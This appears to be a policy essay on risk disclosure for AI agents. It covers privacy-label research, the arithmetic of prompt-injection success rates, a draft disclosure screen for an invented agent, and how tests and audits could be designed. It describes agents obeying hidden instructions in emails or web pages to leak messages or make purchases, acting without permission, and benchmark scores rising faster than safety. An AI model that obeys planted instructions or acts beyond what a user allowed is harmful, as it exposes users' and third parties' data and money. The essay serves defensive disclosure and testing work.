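Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues modeled a privacy label on food nutrition labels. They tested it and two shorter versions against ordinary privacy policies with 789 people, according to the abstract in Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label* reports that people found information faster and more accurately with the new formats and enjoyed reading them more, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the label changed which sites people used.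 A standard layout doesn't guarantee understanding. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, 749 internet users could not reliably work out companies' practices from any of three formats, including two with standardized parts.

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. Developers fill them in, and Apple doesn't verify them. Koch (2022) recorded the traffic of 1,687 apps and found at least 276 that sent data not declared in their labels. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, found problems in 3,423 of the 5,102 apps they tested, or about two-thirds. They had picked apps that handled sensitive data or had a label that conflicted with the privacy policy, so the share across the whole store is probably lower.

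*Honesty is the Best Policy* compared the privacy labels of 474,669 apps with their privacy policies. Of the apps labeled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. Some of those labels may be correct, since developers often copy a policy from a template that mentions data collection their app doesn't do.

Many developers probably made honest mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found that code from the analytics company Flurry collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry's instructions for filling in the label did not mention location. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could make a similar mistake by copying the attack success rate from the model's system card, even though the model's developer measured that rate with different tools and permissions.

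Labels for connected devices, such as cameras and routers, offer a partial remedy. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme has four levels. The lower two rely on the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets the requirements, and the upper two also require testing by an approved laboratory. The US Cyber Trust Mark, under rules the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2024, pairs a logo with a code that people can scan for current details, such as how long the maker will supply security updates. Current details matter even more for agents, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight.

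A label can also be accurate but leave out what its readers care about. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, tried to avoid this by designing risk disclosures with people who would have to read them. They met individually with 11 online workers who review disturbing AI content or prompt AI systems to produce it, 15 people who design such tasks, and three employees of the platforms that connect them. Participants described their own experiences, proposed an ideal warning, then criticized mock-ups.

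The workers wanted specific warnings and a way to get out of a task. One had done an upsetting task that carried no warning, and assumed its designer hadn't seen it as sensitive. Another became distressed partway through a task and wanted to skip the worst parts, but felt there was "no option than to complete it". The study was small and looked at distressing content, not agents. But a company could use the same method by asking people who use an agent which actions they would most regret, and whether they could find the button that stops the agent.

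### What a failure rate means for one user

Users want to know whether an attack will ever succeed against them, which depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to two rates for Anthropic's Chrome extension: the 11.2% from its 2025 pilot and the 0.08% that Anthropic now gives on its help page as an upper limit.

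| Attempts the user meets | At least one success at 11.2% | At least one success at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 55% |

An attacker is more likely than not to succeed within six attempts at the higher rate, and within 867 at the lower rate. Even a rate that sounds negligible can therefore matter for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

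These percentages are only illustrative. The two rates come from different tests, and nobody publishes how many attempts a typical user faces, so n is a guess. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which they are not. Suppose one kind of attack email in ten always works on an agent and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%, and the formula gives 65% for ten attempts. But an attacker who picks one kind at random and sends it ten times has only a 10% chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the email could do much better than the formula predicts.

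The formula is more reliable for comparing results that were counted differently. OpenAI reports a 0.21% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra, while Gray Swan reports 8.5% within 15 attempts. At 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is 3.1%, so the difference in counting could explain much of the gap.

Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose a company runs 123 attacks, the number of test cases in Anthropic's pilot, and none succeeds. If the true rate were 2.4%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result. Statisticians therefore treat any rate up to about 2.4% as compatible with it. Dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

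By the same rule, a company would need about 3,750 trials without a success to support a claim of "less than 0.08%", and more if the trials resembled one another. Anthropic's 123 cases covered only 29 scenarios. If cases within a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. A company that reports zero successes should also report how many attempts it made and how varied they were.

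### A one-screen disclosure for an email and shopping agent

The table is a draft for an imagined agent called Errand. All its figures are invented.

| Heading | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| What you get | Errand answers routine email and buys things you ask for. In our tests, it completed 870 of 1,000 ordinary tasks correctly. |
| What can go wrong | Hidden instructions in an email or web page can make Errand work for someone else. It could send your private messages to a stranger or spend your money. It can also do these things by mistake. |
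| How often in tests | Errand obeyed 3 in 1,000 hidden instructions (an outside laboratory tried 2,000 in October 2026). It did something the user had not allowed in 20 of our 1,000 ordinary tasks. |
| What we don't know | How many attacks you will meet, or how Errand will handle new ones. Your own risk could be higher or lower than these figures. |
| What you can do | Keep "Ask before sending" on. Set a spending limit. Don't connect an inbox that holds other people's secrets. |
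| Who pays | We refund purchases you did not approve, up to $1,000 a year. We do not pay for leaked messages. You may have other legal rights. |
| Last updated | 1 December 2026, for Errand 2.1. We will show you this screen again if the risks or your permissions change. |

Most adults could read this in about a minute. Below it, the company would put two buttons of the same size, "Connect my email" and "Not now".

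The screen states the benefit first because people can't judge whether a risk is worth taking until they know what they get for it. It describes the harm before giving any numbers, since a user can picture a stranger reading their messages more easily than a figure like 0.3%. It gives both failure rates out of the same total and states what each one counts.

The screen lacks a useful comparison with people who do the same errands themselves, the equivalent of the group in a drug trial that doesn't take the drug. Some of these people would also order the wrong item or fall for a phishing email. A company that tested such a group could add the results to the screen as a second column, and the agent might well do better on some tasks.

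Companies are most likely to resist the line about who pays. Anthropic tells users on its help page that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude takes for them, including purchases and messages. That is clear, but only people who find the page will read it. If a company had to put the same sentence beside the "Connect" button, it might decide to offer refunds.

The draft is untested. A company should not rely on it until people who have just read it can explain what "3 in 1,000" counts and name one thing that could go wrong.

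### Where each part belongs

One screen can't hold everything, and people need different facts at different times.

| Place | What to put there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The one-screen account | The user has not yet exposed anything and can still say no |
| Settings | What each permission allows, and the failure rate with it on and off | The user can change the risk on the same screen |
| Approval prompt | The action, the recipient and what the user can't undo | The user needs to judge this action, not agents in general |
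| Technical report | Test methods, numbers of attempts, ranges of uncertainty, and problems still open | Reviewers and auditors need enough detail to check the other three |

General warnings don't belong in an approval prompt. Research on habituation suggests that if every prompt included a sentence about hidden instructions, people would soon stop reading it. A prompt for Matt Robb's keyboard sale might have read, "Give your home address to this buyer, whom you have not met? You can't take this back." That would have given Robb the information he needed without mentioning AI risk.

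The settings screen should give a rate for each mode because turning off approvals changes the risk. A user who picks "always allow" should also see a few examples of actions the agent could then take without asking, chosen from those that surprised earlier users.

The technical report can be long, provided nothing in it would unpleasantly surprise someone who read only the setup screen. Each figure on that screen should link to the passage in the report that explains the test behind it. The company should also keep a copy of the setup screen on its help page, since users may want to see it again after something goes wrong.

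### Do numbers mislead people?

Figures can mislead readers. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people read about the same rate of increase in one of two formats. Of those who saw it as "1 in X", 76.5% considered it high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who saw a percentage. Participants in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* rated their own risk of side effects well above the figures they had just read. However, the scale allowed only whole percentages, so nobody could enter the correct answer where the true risk was 0.1% or less.

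Very small risks are hard to convey in any format. According to *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood risks stated with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% said they understood those with large denominators. Companies can't avoid large denominators if their agents fail less than 1% of the time.

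Words don't solve the problem, because the same patients disagreed widely about what "good" and "very good" meant. Replacing a vague word with a number can help. University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version* describes a one-page sheet about the drug mifepristone that listed fever as affecting 48% of patients instead of calling it "common". The researchers compared the sheet with two other versions in a randomized trial with 330 women, and it did better than the FDA's.

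At a meeting of the FDA's advisers, one of them, Dr. Brewer, raised a subtler objection, that when the evidence is very uncertain, a sentence of description is "far preferable" to a number. This is a good reason not to show a personal risk on the Errand screen, since that figure would depend on a guess about how many attacks the user will meet. It is a weaker reason to leave out test results, because they are facts about what happened in a test, and a user who sees none may assume that the rate is zero.

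Companies shouldn't expect the numbers to make people more careful. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) found much stronger evidence that the format of a number changes how people see a risk than that it changes what they do. In another FDA study, of about 4,800 people with high cholesterol, adding figures to an advertisement improved recall but didn't change whether people intended to take the drug. The numbers are still useful if they help some people decide and let others compare products, but the spending limit will probably prevent more harm.

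### Would the figures help attackers?

An attacker learns very little from an attack success rate alone. Anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent and try attacks on it, and a serious attacker would do so whatever the company published. The text of a working attack would be more useful to an attacker, so a company has good reason to withhold it until it has fixed the weakness.

A breakdown by technique is harder to publish safely. If a company reported that attacks hidden in calendar invitations worked ten times as often as those in email, it would be showing attackers which method to use. It could instead report results by type of harm, such as leaked messages or unwanted purchases, and give the breakdown by technique only to auditors until it had fixed the problem. Users need to know the types of harm anyway, and few could do much with a list of techniques.

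Publishing the rates might also lead attackers to target the weakest product on the market. This would put that product's users at greater risk, although they also have the most reason to want to know its rate.

### Does candor punish the honest company?

It probably does when only one company is candid, as the criticism of Anthropic's 11.2% suggests. Customers could in principle treat a competitor's missing figure as a bad sign, but most wouldn't know it was missing.

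Several task designers in Qian and colleagues' study also feared that detailed warnings would put workers off. But a platform employee thought that telling workers the actual likelihood of seeing harmful content "would help [platforms] get more people doing the work". If people imagine something worse than the truth, a number can reassure them. The FDA's finding that numbers left people's intentions unchanged also suggests that companies may overestimate the commercial damage from disclosing risks.

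The best solution is for every company to publish the same risk figure at the same time. An honest company then loses nothing by disclosing its figure, and a good result becomes an advantage. This requires a common test and either a rule or a powerful buyer to make companies use it. A large employer or an app store could require the figure before any law did.

### What a common test would have to settle

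Anthropic's results show that a reported success rate can depend heavily on the test. Before adding extra safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of zero for Opus 5 on the test it was retiring and 3.8% on the harder replacement. A company free to choose its test could truthfully report either figure.

A standard would have to specify at least the number of attempts at each scenario, whether attackers may adapt, which safeguards are on, and whether the agent runs in the default mode for new users. It should count scenarios where the agent never opened the malicious page separately from those where it read the page and resisted the attack. It should also measure mistakes the agent makes when there is no attacker, including over long chains of tasks, since a company could otherwise improve its score by working only on preventing hijacking.

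Any fixed test becomes less reliable over time, because developers train their models against known attacks, sometimes without meaning to train on the test itself, and scores then improve faster than safety does. The organization running the test would have to keep part of it secret and replace the attacks regularly. It should also run each new edition on a few older products, so that people can tell whether scores rose because agents became safer or because the test became easier.

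An outside auditor should check the arithmetic, but the Apple labels suggest starting with whether the disclosure matches what the product does. For Errand, the auditor would test the version on sale with its normal settings, confirm that the company refunds purchases, and compare the public list of known problems with the internal one. The auditor would also need the power to order a correction after an update.

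Outside review can still miss important things. Drug companies write the official drug labels, and the FDA reviews and approves them. Schwartz and Woloshin report that the label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved higher dose damages the kidneys, but did not mention that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. An auditor of agents would probably have less expertise and less power than the FDA, and might depend on fees from the companies it checks. Publishing the audit report would at least let others look for what the auditor missed.

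### When a company should restrict the feature instead

Safety engineers use warnings only for dangers they can't remove or guard against. Some agent features should therefore stay off, or work only within limits, even if the company describes their risks well.

The clearest case is harm that nobody can undo and that the user has no realistic chance of preventing. An agent with all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an example, because it can leak private messages and compensation can't make them private again. The company could block messages to new recipients during any task in which the agent reads outside material, or require approval for each one. It could also move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, which would have made Summer Yue's emergency a minor inconvenience.

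A company should also restrict a feature when the harm falls mainly on people who never see the setup screen, such as a friend whose medical news is in the user's inbox.

If a million users each faced one attack, a failure rate of 0.08% would mean about 800 successful attacks. That rate may still look acceptable to one person deciding whether to connect an inbox. Only the company sees the total, so it can't leave the whole decision to individual users.

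Sometimes people don't understand the explanation. If a company has rewritten a permission screen several times and most new users still can't say what "always allow" covers, the company should narrow the permission to match what users think it covers. Robb believed Muse would check with him before giving out his address, and Meta could have designed it to do so.

Restrictions will deprive some users of a feature they would have used safely and lead others to move to a less careful product. A company can let informed adults lift a limit that protects only themselves, such as a cap on spending, but it has much less reason to let them lift one that protects the people who write to them.
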